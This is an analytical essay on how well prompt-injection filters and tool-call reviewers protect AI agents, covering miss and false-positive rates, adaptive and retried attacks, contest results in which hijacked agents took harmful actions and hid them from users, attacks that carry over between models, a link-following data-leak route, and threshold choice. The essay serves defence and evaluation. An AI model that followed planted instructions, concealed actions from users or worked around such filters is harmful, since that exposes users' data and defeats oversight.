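An attack that gets past the filter can still fail, because the agent may not follow the planted instruction. If the agent followed one in ten of the instructions that got through, only 0.1 percent of attempts would succeed, and the attacker would need 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

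### Are the attempts independent?

A classifier gives the same text the same score each time, so an attacker gains nothing by sending one flagged email 458 times. A text that passes once will likewise keep passing until someone changes the filter.

Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 companies, each using a filter that misses 1 percent of attacks. If the filters' misses were independent, about ten copies would get through. But if all the companies run the same classifier at the same threshold, either all 1,000 copies get through or none do. The average over many different emails is still ten, but an attacker who can check emails beforehand can test different ones until one gets past the filter, then send it to all 1,000 companies. Checking is easy when the filter is openly available, as PIGuard and Prompt Guard are, because the attacker can run it without alerting anyone.

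A public contest provides some evidence on both repetition and reuse, though it tested models, not filters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attempt succeeded if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

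For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers gained by continuing to try. But the successes were not spread evenly across scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If they had divided their attempts equally, and each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Some scenarios may have been much harder than others, or participants, who were free to choose, may have concentrated on a few.

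The contest also showed that a working attack can succeed in other scenarios and against other models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44 to 81 percent worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten only weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

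Some attacks that had beaten a model failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model. A language model's output can vary between runs, so resending the same text may help an attacker against an agent or reviewer built on one, but not against a fixed classifier.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers could beat 12 published defences by adapting to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

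Later tests found the same pattern, with smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which an attacker revised after seeing how the defended agent responded. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Among the defences that did best against fixed attacks, which included PIGuard, adaptive attacks reached success rates as high as 50 percent.

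Those models are small, but much stronger ones can show the same pattern. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that recent Gemini models fall for fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from the public contest. They tested Gemini models and others in 100 new scenarios, using an automated attacker that could make up to 320 attempts at each. The attacker tried to get the model to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. The researchers chose harmless calls so that a model couldn't pass the test merely by recognising dangerous actions.

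Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 percent of scenarios but resisted all 320 in only 66 percent. If every attempt had had the same small chance of success, it would have resisted all 320 in about 74 percent. The attacker may have improved by learning from earlier failures, though 100 scenarios are too few to be sure.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model for this test, so it measures the model's own resistance. They left those defences on in a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash. An earlier automated attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, and their own attack succeeded in 6, with at most 25 attempts per scenario. Success was much rarer than in the main test, where attacks on the same model almost always succeeded by the end. The difference is due to the outside defences or the different scenarios.

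### When an imperfect filter is worth having

Willison (2025) complains that whenever he discusses prompt injection online, someone replies that no security fix is perfect, so a defence that works 99 percent of the time is still worthwhile. This reply is more persuasive when the person making it identifies which of Willison's premises fails for a particular system.

A filter can make retrying too expensive. An attacker who gains *V* from a success and spends *c* on each attempt profits only if the chance of success exceeds *c*/*V*. If every attack would succeed without the filter, a 1 percent miss rate multiplies the average cost of a success by 100. That could end attacks that take a person an hour to tailor to each victim, but it matters less for automated emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

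The software can also limit the number of attempts. If the filter misses 1 percent of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who is locked out after three flags has a 3 percent chance of getting through first. With a limit of 20 flags, the chance is 18 percent. Anthropic has a similar limit for the tool-call reviewer in Claude Code, which goes back to asking the user for approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

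A strict limit also produces false positives. If the filter has a 1 percent false-positive rate with independent errors, about 8 percent of harmless tasks with 100 items would get at least three flags. A limit on one sender or session also doesn't stop an attacker from opening new accounts, moving on to other victims, or testing privately.

A provider that serves many customers can shorten the time an attack stays reusable. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said at the launch of the Atlas browser that the company had prioritised systems for quickly identifying and blocking new attack campaigns. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, approved of this but pointed out that it doesn't help the users who are hit first. The provider also has to notice the attack. A filter doesn't flag the attacks it misses, and its flags on an attacker's failed attempts can be hard to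 find among the false positives.

Finally, a single successful attack may not matter much. Willison himself acknowledged in 2022 that a defence that is 95 percent effective might be good enough for some applications, such as one where a user types something malicious and gets a strange answer that nobody else sees. The filter in the million-output example lets through one attack a day. A company may accept 365 successful attacks a year if the worst result is a bad summary, but it is unlikely to accept one that leaks its customer database.

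Willison's objections are stronger for an agent that writes and runs code. In August 2026, he accepted that Anthropic's automatic reviewer was better than constantly asking people for approval. He still worried about the 11 percent of dangerous commands it had let through, and looked for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Does a second filter help?

Adding a second filter looks like an easy way to close a 1 percent gap. If two filters each miss 1 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. In general, the share that both miss is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second also misses:

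| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% |

Two classifiers trained on similar examples could easily be near the bottom of this table. An input filter and a tool-call reviewer are more likely to make different mistakes, because the filter judges a text's wording and the reviewer judges an action. Developers can measure how often their mistakes overlap by running both on the same attacks.

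Two filters that rarely miss the same attacks on a test set may do so more often when an attacker adapts. Suppose the attacker can see which filter raised a flag. Finding a text that passes the first filter takes 100 attempts on average. If the text still passes the first filter after small changes, and each changed version has a 1 percent chance of passing the second, another 100 attempts should be enough. The attacker would then need about 200 attempts instead of 10,000. Developers can make this harder by not revealing which filter blocked a text.

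When either of two filters can block an item, their false-positive rates nearly add. If each has a 1 percent false-positive rate and their errors are independent, together they flag 1.99 percent of harmless items. In the million-output example, false flags would rise from 9,999 to 19,898 a day. The share of harmless 100-item tasks with at least one false flag would rise from 63 to 87 percent.

A second filter adds no false positives if it wrongly flags exactly the same items as the first. Ideally, the two filters would share their false positives but not their misses, but similar filters are likely to share both.

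Blocking an item only when both filters flag it, rather than when either does, reduces false positives but lets through any attack that either filter misses. A two-stage reviewer works this way if its second stage can overrule a flag from the first.

Willison worries that layers can give a false sense of security, since an attack that has become harder may still be possible. That doesn't make layers useless, but developers can't support the figure of 1 in 10,000 by multiplying two published miss rates. They need evidence about attacks on both filters together.

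### What can zero successes show?

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from recent tests in which every attack failed. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex publicly available on 17 July 2026. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

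Anthropic reports these results:

| Agent | With the automatic reviewer | With unrestricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% | 0.09% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Anthropic describes the first result as no successes in 720 attempts, but the true success rate could still be above zero. The largest rate that would produce no successes in *n* independent attempts at least 5 percent of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, this upper bound is about 0.4 percent. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success within about 167 independent tries.

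But ten runs of the same scenario aren't ten independent attacks. If a scenario either always works or never does, repeating it adds little, and the test effectively has 72 observations. The upper bound is then about 4 percent, and it applies to the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten runs.

The result is also weak evidence about Claude Code's filters. Without them, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, consistent with two successes in 2,160 runs, so the filters had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex results are better evidence about a reviewer, since the success rate fell by about 69 percent when it was on. That is a large reduction, but far from 99 percent. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

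Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not among those reported. The test therefore measures how well the newer systems resist attacks written for an older model, not what an attacker could achieve by targeting Claude Code's current reviewer directly. Within three weeks of Anthropic's post, the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an attack on that reviewer with Opus 5 that worked 80 percent of the time, though Willison later agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection.

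The public email challenge had more attempts and many independent attackers. Its 2,000 participants made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an assistant, and all failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against acting on instructions in emails. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.05 percent if every attempt was independent, or 0.15 percent if each person counts as one attempt. The volume of incoming email also got the assistant's Google account suspended, so even this contest had a limit on attempts.

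Willison found the result surprising and took it as evidence that training has made these attacks much harder. He still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

The main Gemini test shows why his caution is reasonable. Three weaker attacking models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. Those results alone imply that attacks could succeed in at most about 3 percent of scenarios, but that bound holds only for attackers like those three. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon itself as the attacker, it succeeded in 13 percent.

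### Controls that don't need to recognise an attack

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and he uses the defence against SQL injection as his model of a good one. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database to run. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database treats whatever is in the name field as a name. The program doesn't have to tell attacks from ordinary names, so there is no miss rate for an attacker to exploit.

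Developers sometimes forget to use parameterised queries, but Willison points out that correcting the mistake restores full protection. Fixing a filter is less certain to work. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses in Anthropic's reviewer, Anthropic strengthened it and Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had caught.

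Language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query, because instructions and data reach the model in a single input. Developers can instead limit what a hijacked agent could do. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents that kind of theft. It doesn't prevent all harm, since an agent without access to private data might still delete something. It also rules out many useful assistants, such as one that reads incoming email and answers it using the owner's files.

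Willison also summarises a 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that describes several more specific designs. Three of them show what each restriction costs:

| Design | Effect on attacks | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can start actions but never sees their results | Planted text can't reach it through a tool | It can't read an email or a web page |
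| The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Planted text can spoil a message but not change who receives it | It can't change its plan because of what it reads |
| A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no | Planted text can change only that answer | It can't use anything else in the file |

An agent that uses the second design could send a user's schedule to the user's boss, but it would fail some of the AgentDyn tasks, where instructions on a website require the agent to take an unplanned step partway through.

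CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is more flexible. According to Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), one model receives only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details such as an email address from untrusted text. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies rules based on that origin. One rule might allow emails to trusted addresses but require the user's approval for any other. Someone has to write and maintain those rules, and if they trigger too many approval requests, users may start approving everything.

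Fixed rules can also have gaps. Anthropic's web-reading tool for Claude could originally open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page the tool had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used the third condition to make Claude reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened. This closed that route whatever wording an attacker used, but Claude lost a useful function.

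Some evidence suggests that simple controls hold up under repeated attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence setups against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets and adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check on the model's responses, written in ordinary code, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is practical only when the developer can specify in advance what must not get out.

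There is less evidence for more complex controls. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, against attackers who know the rules and may also try to trick users into approving an action. When the paper appeared in June, no one yet knew whether such systems would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

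A fixed restriction disrupts work more predictably than a filter does. A filter interrupts some harmless tasks by mistake, and users can't tell beforehand which ones. An agent that can't send email fails every task that requires sending one, but its users know this before they start and can send the email themselves.

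## How should the threshold be chosen?

A developer who knew how harmful each kind of mistake is, and how often attacks arrive, could calculate the best threshold for a filter, but few developers know either. The practical alternative is to pick a tolerable false-positive rate and accept the resulting detection rate. Both methods depend on a filter's scores behaving the same way in live traffic as in testing, and recent measurements suggest that they often don't.

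### The curve of operating points

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a filter's detection rate (vertical axis) against its false-positive rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. When the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing, the point is in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right, reaching the top right corner when the filter flags everything. A perfect filter would reach the top left corner, and a filter that flags items at random stays on the diagonal between the bottom left and top right corners.

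One operating point is clearly better than another if it detects more intrusions and has a lower false positive rate. Otherwise, the better choice depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* gives the example of a detector that catches 80 percent of intrusions with a 10 percent false positive rate at one setting, and 90 percent with a 20 percent false positive rate at another.

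### The cost rule

Take a single item that has a probability *p* of being an attack. Let *F* be the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

The filter should flag an item when the odds that it is an attack exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss does 600 times as much harm as a false positive, the filter should flag anything with more than a 1 in 601 chance of being an attack, even though nearly all flags near that threshold will be wrong.

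Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, apply the same reasoning to the whole curve. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the expected cost per item is:

*b*(1 − *d*)*M* + (1 − *b*)*fF*

Lowering the threshold slightly raises *d* by a small amount Δ*d* and *f* by a small amount Δ*f*. This saves *b*Δ*d* × *M* in misses and adds (1 − *b*)Δ*f* × *F* in false positives. The developer should keep lowering the threshold until the two are equal, which happens where:

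Δ*d* / Δ*f* = (1 − *b*) / *b* × *F* / *M*

The left side of the equation is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve is steep at the left, where allowing a few false positives lets the filter catch many more attacks, and flattens towards the right. Rare attacks make the right side of the equation large, which moves the best point towards the steep end, where the filter flags little. The best point moves the other way as misses become worse relative to false positives. In Provost and Fawcett's example, harmless items outnumber the others by five to one. The best point has a slope of 5 if both errors are equally bad, and a slope of 1/5 if a miss is 25 times as bad as a false positive.

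The rule for one item and the rule for the ROC curve are equivalent. The curve's slope at a given score is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which attacks receive that score divided by the rate at which harmless items do. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds of an attack gives the odds that an item with that score is an attack.

A developer can also discard some filters without knowing the costs of errors. Provost and Fawcett draw the curves of all the candidates on one graph and stretch a line tightly around their upper left edge. A filter whose curve never touches that line can't have the lowest expected cost, whatever the error costs or base rate. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) similarly uses expected cost to find the best operating point for one intrusion detector or for two combined.

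A filter also has to be cheaper than having no filter, which costs *bM* per item because every attack gets through. Subtracting the filter's cost from that gives the condition:

*d* / *f* > (1 − *b*) / *b* × *F* / *M*

In words, the odds that a flag is right must exceed the cost ratio.

### An example with a million tool calls

Suppose a tool-call reviewer screens 1,000,000 calls a day, of which 100 come from attacks, and the developer is choosing between two thresholds:

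| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks caught | 95 | 80 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 20 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 1,000 |

The low threshold catches 15 more attacks and raises about 9,000 more false flags, or 600 for each extra attack. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 600 false flags. Here is the total daily cost, counted in false flags, for three possible costs of a miss:

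| Cost of one miss | No filter | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 10,049 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,499 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 21,000 | 14,999 |

If a miss is less than 12.5 times as bad as a false flag, using no filter does the least harm. The high threshold is best if a miss is between 12.5 and about 600 times as bad, and the low threshold is best between about 600 and about 198,000. Above that, blocking every call is best, which amounts to taking the tool away from the agent.

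Justifying a threshold requires comparing it with other thresholds as well as with no filter. The low threshold is better than no filter once a miss is about 105 times as bad as a false flag, but the high threshold is better still when that ratio is between 105 and 600.

To use the result, the developer has to estimate the harm a false flag does. If a person spends five minutes checking each one, 600 false flags take 50 hours, so the low threshold is worth using if an average missed attack does more damage than losing 50 hours of staff time. If the software blocks the call automatically, the harm is a delayed or lost task instead.

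Choosing the right threshold depends on an accurate estimate of the base rate. With 10 attacks a day instead of 100, the break-even point rises from 600 false flags to about 6,000, and with 1,000 attacks it falls to about 60. Public estimates of how common attacks are differ by far more than that. The harm from a miss also depends on how often the agent carries out the attacks that reach it. If it would carry out only one in ten, a miss does a tenth as much harm, on average, as a successful attack.

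A lower threshold's extra detection is worth less when attackers can retry. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting through after 4 attempts at the high threshold and 14 at the low one. Someone who can make 100 attempts will almost certainly get through at either threshold.

### Working to a false-positive budget

A developer who can't estimate these costs can set a limit on the false-positive rate and choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson criterion. Provost and Fawcett point out that the best filter may depend on the limit, so a developer who changes the limit should compare the filters again.

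The limit on false positives can come from staffing. Two people who each check 12 flags an hour for eight hours can handle 192 flags a day. With a million calls a day, that allows a false-positive rate of about 0.02 percent.

Jacob and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge prompt-injection filters this way. A classifier normally picks whichever label it gives the higher probability, which treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. Jacob and colleagues instead set four target false-positive rates and used the ROC curve to find a threshold that gave a rate close to each. The table applies the results for their largest filter, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to a day with a million items and 100 attacks. The last column gives the extra false flags per extra attack caught, compared with the row above (or with no filter, for the top row).

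| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False flags | Extra false flags per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 500 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 1,000 | 28 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 5,000 | 178 |
| 1% | 94.8% | 9,999 | 714 |

Each increase in the false-positive budget catches more attacks, but with more false flags for each additional attack caught. A developer who chooses a budget of 1 percent over 0.5 percent is implicitly treating one missed attack as worse than 714 false flags.

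Published detection rates can be misleading without this kind of test. At its default threshold of 0.5, Meta's first PromptGuard caught 22.8 percent of the attacks in the PromptShield test set and flagged 2.9 percent of harmless prompts. Jacob and colleagues doubted that any model provider would accept a filter that blocked 3 percent of harmless use. They had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring false positives down to about 1 percent, which cut detection to 12.8 percent. Meta had reported 71 percent detection at the same false-positive rate on its own tests.

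The area under the ROC curve can even rank filters in the wrong order. PromptGuard had an area of 0.874 and InjecGuard had 0.765, but at a 1 percent false positive rate InjecGuard caught more attacks, 20.4 percent compared with 12.8 percent. Some other filters had no usable threshold for the strictest false positive targets, which can happen when too many harmless prompts share the top score.

Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same data they used to measure detection, so the results are somewhat optimistic. They acknowledged this and recommended using separate data.

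Researchers often use a false positive rate of 1 percent as the standard limit, but when attacks are rare, most flags at that rate would still be false. If one item in 1,000 were an attack, only 9 percent of a filter's flags would be correct, even if it caught every attack.

### How much detection remains at 1 percent?

Liu measured what fifteen filters could catch within a 1 percent budget on AgentDojo, τ-bench and a third benchmark, BIPIA, which consists of emails, tables and answers to coding questions with instructions inserted into them. These are the detection rates for six of the filters:

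| Filter | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen filters on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. If one tool output in 1,000 contained an attack like AgentDojo's, about 0.2 percent of PIGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 0.1 percent for a program that flagged outputs at random. For Horizon-Labs, 7.6 percent of flags would be correct.

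A filter's detection rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, and neither value was statistically significant. The filters' false-positive rankings were much more consistent across benchmarks.

Liu traced PIGuard's BIPIA score to its training data, which contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test appear there, but the training inputs have the same form, with similar instructions inserted into similar emails and tables. The form seems to matter more than the wording. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench's outputs, but only as short prompts. At its operating point for τ-bench, it caught 52.1 percent of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8 percent of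 the outputs containing one of the other nine.

A change that cuts false positives at the default threshold may do little to improve detection when the threshold is set to allow at most 1 percent false positives. Removing the YAML labels from AgentDojo's outputs reduced PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold by two thirds, but with false positives limited to 1 percent, its detection rate rose only from 2.1 to 3.0 percent.

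These results are also somewhat optimistic because Liu set each threshold using the harmless items from the same test, whereas a developer has to set it in advance. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) likewise found in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that the best type of filter changed with the test data, and that a simple word-based model sometimes competed with much larger ones.

### When moving the threshold doesn't help

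Tuning a threshold on ordinary test data may not produce a meaningful setting. Shire and Kim trained their DeBERTa-v3 filter five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on a validation set. The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The filters performed almost identically on ordinary test data. Nearly all attacks scored close to 1 and nearly all harmless prompts close to 0, so almost any threshold in between gave the same result.

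The choice of threshold made little difference to over-defense either. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in search of one that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10 percent of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. None of their three trained filters had one. The lowest rates they could reach while keeping the F1 score were:

| Filter | Lowest share of harmless security prompts flagged |
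|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 22.6% |
| Word-based classifier | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 27.7% |

The first and last figures are averages over five training runs, but no single run reached 10 percent. In one DeBERTa-v3 run, 32.1 percent of the harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also let many attacks through.

The F1 requirement makes the search harder than it would be for some deployers. Shire and Kim calculated F1 on a test set in which more than half the prompts were attacks, so the score gives detection far more weight than a developer facing rare attacks might. Without that requirement, a DistilBERT filter could flag 5 percent or fewer of their harmless security prompts, but it would catch only 78.9 percent of attacks. That result also depends on using the test labels to choose the threshold.

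### Calibration and confident misses

A developer could apply the cost rule directly to a filter's scores if the scores were calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90 percent of the items that score 0.9 are attacks. But calibration depends on the share of items that are attacks. Suppose a filter is calibrated on a test set that is half attacks, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only one live item in 10,000 is an attack, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09 percent.

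A developer can keep to a strict false-positive budget by collecting harmless items from the live system and setting the threshold so that only the allowed share scores above it. This method doesn't require calibrated scores, although Akinrele and Gowda argue that filters need them to keep to such a budget. With or without calibrated scores, the filter will stay within budget only if the scores that harmless items receive don't change afterwards.

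Calibration also doesn't correct a filter that confuses two kinds of text. Shire and Kim applied temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant to make its scores less extreme. This halved the average gap between the scores and the actual share of attacks. But the DeBERTa-v3 filter still flagged 38.3 percent of the harmless security prompts, the same as before, because temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or move any of them across 0.5.

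In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold for each of three filters so that it flagged 1 percent of harmless standalone prompts, then applied the same threshold to other material to test how the false-positive rate changed. The attacks in the last column were instructions in a document telling the model to change how it answered, for example by writing in code or replacing words with emojis.

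| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless documents flagged | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks in documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0% | 14.5% | 19.2% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 1.0% | 2.7% | 13.0% | 96.7% |

ProtectAI v2 exceeded its budget fortyfold on documents and still missed most of the attacks in them. When Biswas gave the documents to a small open model, the attacks each filter had missed worked about as often as those it had caught, so the filters were not just missing attacks that would have failed anyway.

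Biswas emphasises how confident the filters were when they missed attacks. Confidence is measured as 1 minus the attack score, averaged over the missed attacks, and it was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to calculate it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every missed attack had to score below the threshold. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so the measure could not have been lower than 0.97. The average score of all the attacks in the last column, caught or missed, doesn't depend on the threshold. It was 0.15 for ProtectAI v2 and 0.005 or less for both versions of Prompt Guard 2, so these filters did rate most of the attacks as safe.

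A new threshold can help only if the filter still tends to score attacks higher than harmless items. On the same attacks, ProtectAI v2 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, so changing its threshold would not fix it. Biswas also asked a general language model whether each document contained an injection. The model missed 80.5 percent of the attacks, but it flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless documents and its area under the curve was 0.91. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks while staying within the false-positive budget.

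A standard calibration check can miss this problem because it averages over all items, and most are harmless. Biswas tested Prompt Guard 2 (86M) on 778 harmless documents and 60 with planted scams or misinformation. Its average calibration error was 0.06 on the full set but 0.91 on the 60 attacks alone. If one item in 10,000 were an attack, a filter could score every attack zero and add at most 0.0001 to the average error.

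### How many harmless samples does a claim need?

The upper bound of about 3/*n* for a test in which every attack fails also applies to a test with no false flags. Any false flags raise the number of independent harmless items needed:

| Claim about the false-positive rate | Items needed with no false flags | With one false flag | With three false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 300 | 470 | 770 |
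| below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |

Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs. That result supports a claim that its false-positive rate is below 0.9 percent, but not that it is below 0.1 percent. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent would raise about 9,000 false flags in a million harmless outputs. If its errors were independent, it would interrupt nearly 60 percent of tasks with 100 harmless outputs.

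Small samples also make the threshold unreliable. Biswas had 399 harmless prompts, so a 1 percent budget meant finding a score that only about four of them exceeded. A different 399 prompts could have produced quite a different threshold. The true false-positive rate of a threshold chosen this way could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent, even on prompts of the same kind. For a budget of 0.1 percent, 399 prompts are too few to choose a threshold.

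Measuring the detection rate precisely also requires enough attacks. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) missed 21.7 percent of Biswas's 60 scam and misinformation attacks, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 12 to 33 percent. In the million-call example, the break-even cost of 600 depends on a 15-point difference in detection rate. If the real difference were 5 points, it would be 1,800.

### Should precision or detection come first?

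*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for precision. It describes the reviewer that checks code changes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer looks for bugs and vulnerabilities in finished code, not for planted instructions or dangerous tool calls. The paper argues that defences often fail because they are impractical, and that users will bypass one that is slow or noisy. OpenAI accepted a modest loss of detection to keep developers' trust.

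They express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

This is the cost rule plus the time a person spends checking every comment, right or wrong. On its own, the formula doesn't require high precision. If a real bug would take up ten hours, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15, a comment is worthwhile once its chance of being right reaches about 5 percent. The argument for much higher precision therefore depends on the claim that people stop using a noisy tool.

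OpenAI's figures are consistent with that claim but don't test it. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments, and over 80 percent of reactions to comments were positive. Trębacz and colleagues don't report what happened to usage when the reviewer was noisier. Bugs are also far more common than planted instructions, which makes high precision easier for a code reviewer than for a security filter.

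OpenAI reverses the priority for the automated checks it uses while training models to write code, accepting false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible.

The case for detection is strongest when harm is irreversible. A wrongly blocked email can go out a few minutes later, but nobody can recall a customer database that an agent has sent to an attacker. One such miss could easily do more harm than thousands of false flags, which favours a low threshold, or a design that doesn't let the agent send the database at all.

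However, the cost rule assumes that every flag stops an attack, which isn't true if people ignore flags. Suppose a person has to act on each flag in the million-call example. The low threshold raises 95 correct flags and the high threshold raises 80, so the low threshold stops more attacks only if people act on its correct flags more than 84 percent as often as they would at the high threshold. They would also have more than nine times as many flags to read. In the experiment with simulated login alarms, people performed fairly well when 86 percent of alarms were false, but at the low threshold 99 percent of flags would be false. If the software blocks calls automatically, attention matters less, though annoyed users may still switch the filter off.

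A developer can use different thresholds for different calls. Suppose 10,000 of the million daily calls could do irreversible harm, such as sending data outside the company or deleting backups. Applying the low threshold only to those calls would produce about 100 false flags a day instead of 9,999, and the developer could apply the high threshold to the rest.

### Delayed and graded responses

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting a calculated time after an alarm before acting on it. The optimal waiting time is hard to implement, so the paper also derives a simpler policy. In simulations, the simpler policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than common alternatives, including "m-strike" rules based on a count of alarms.

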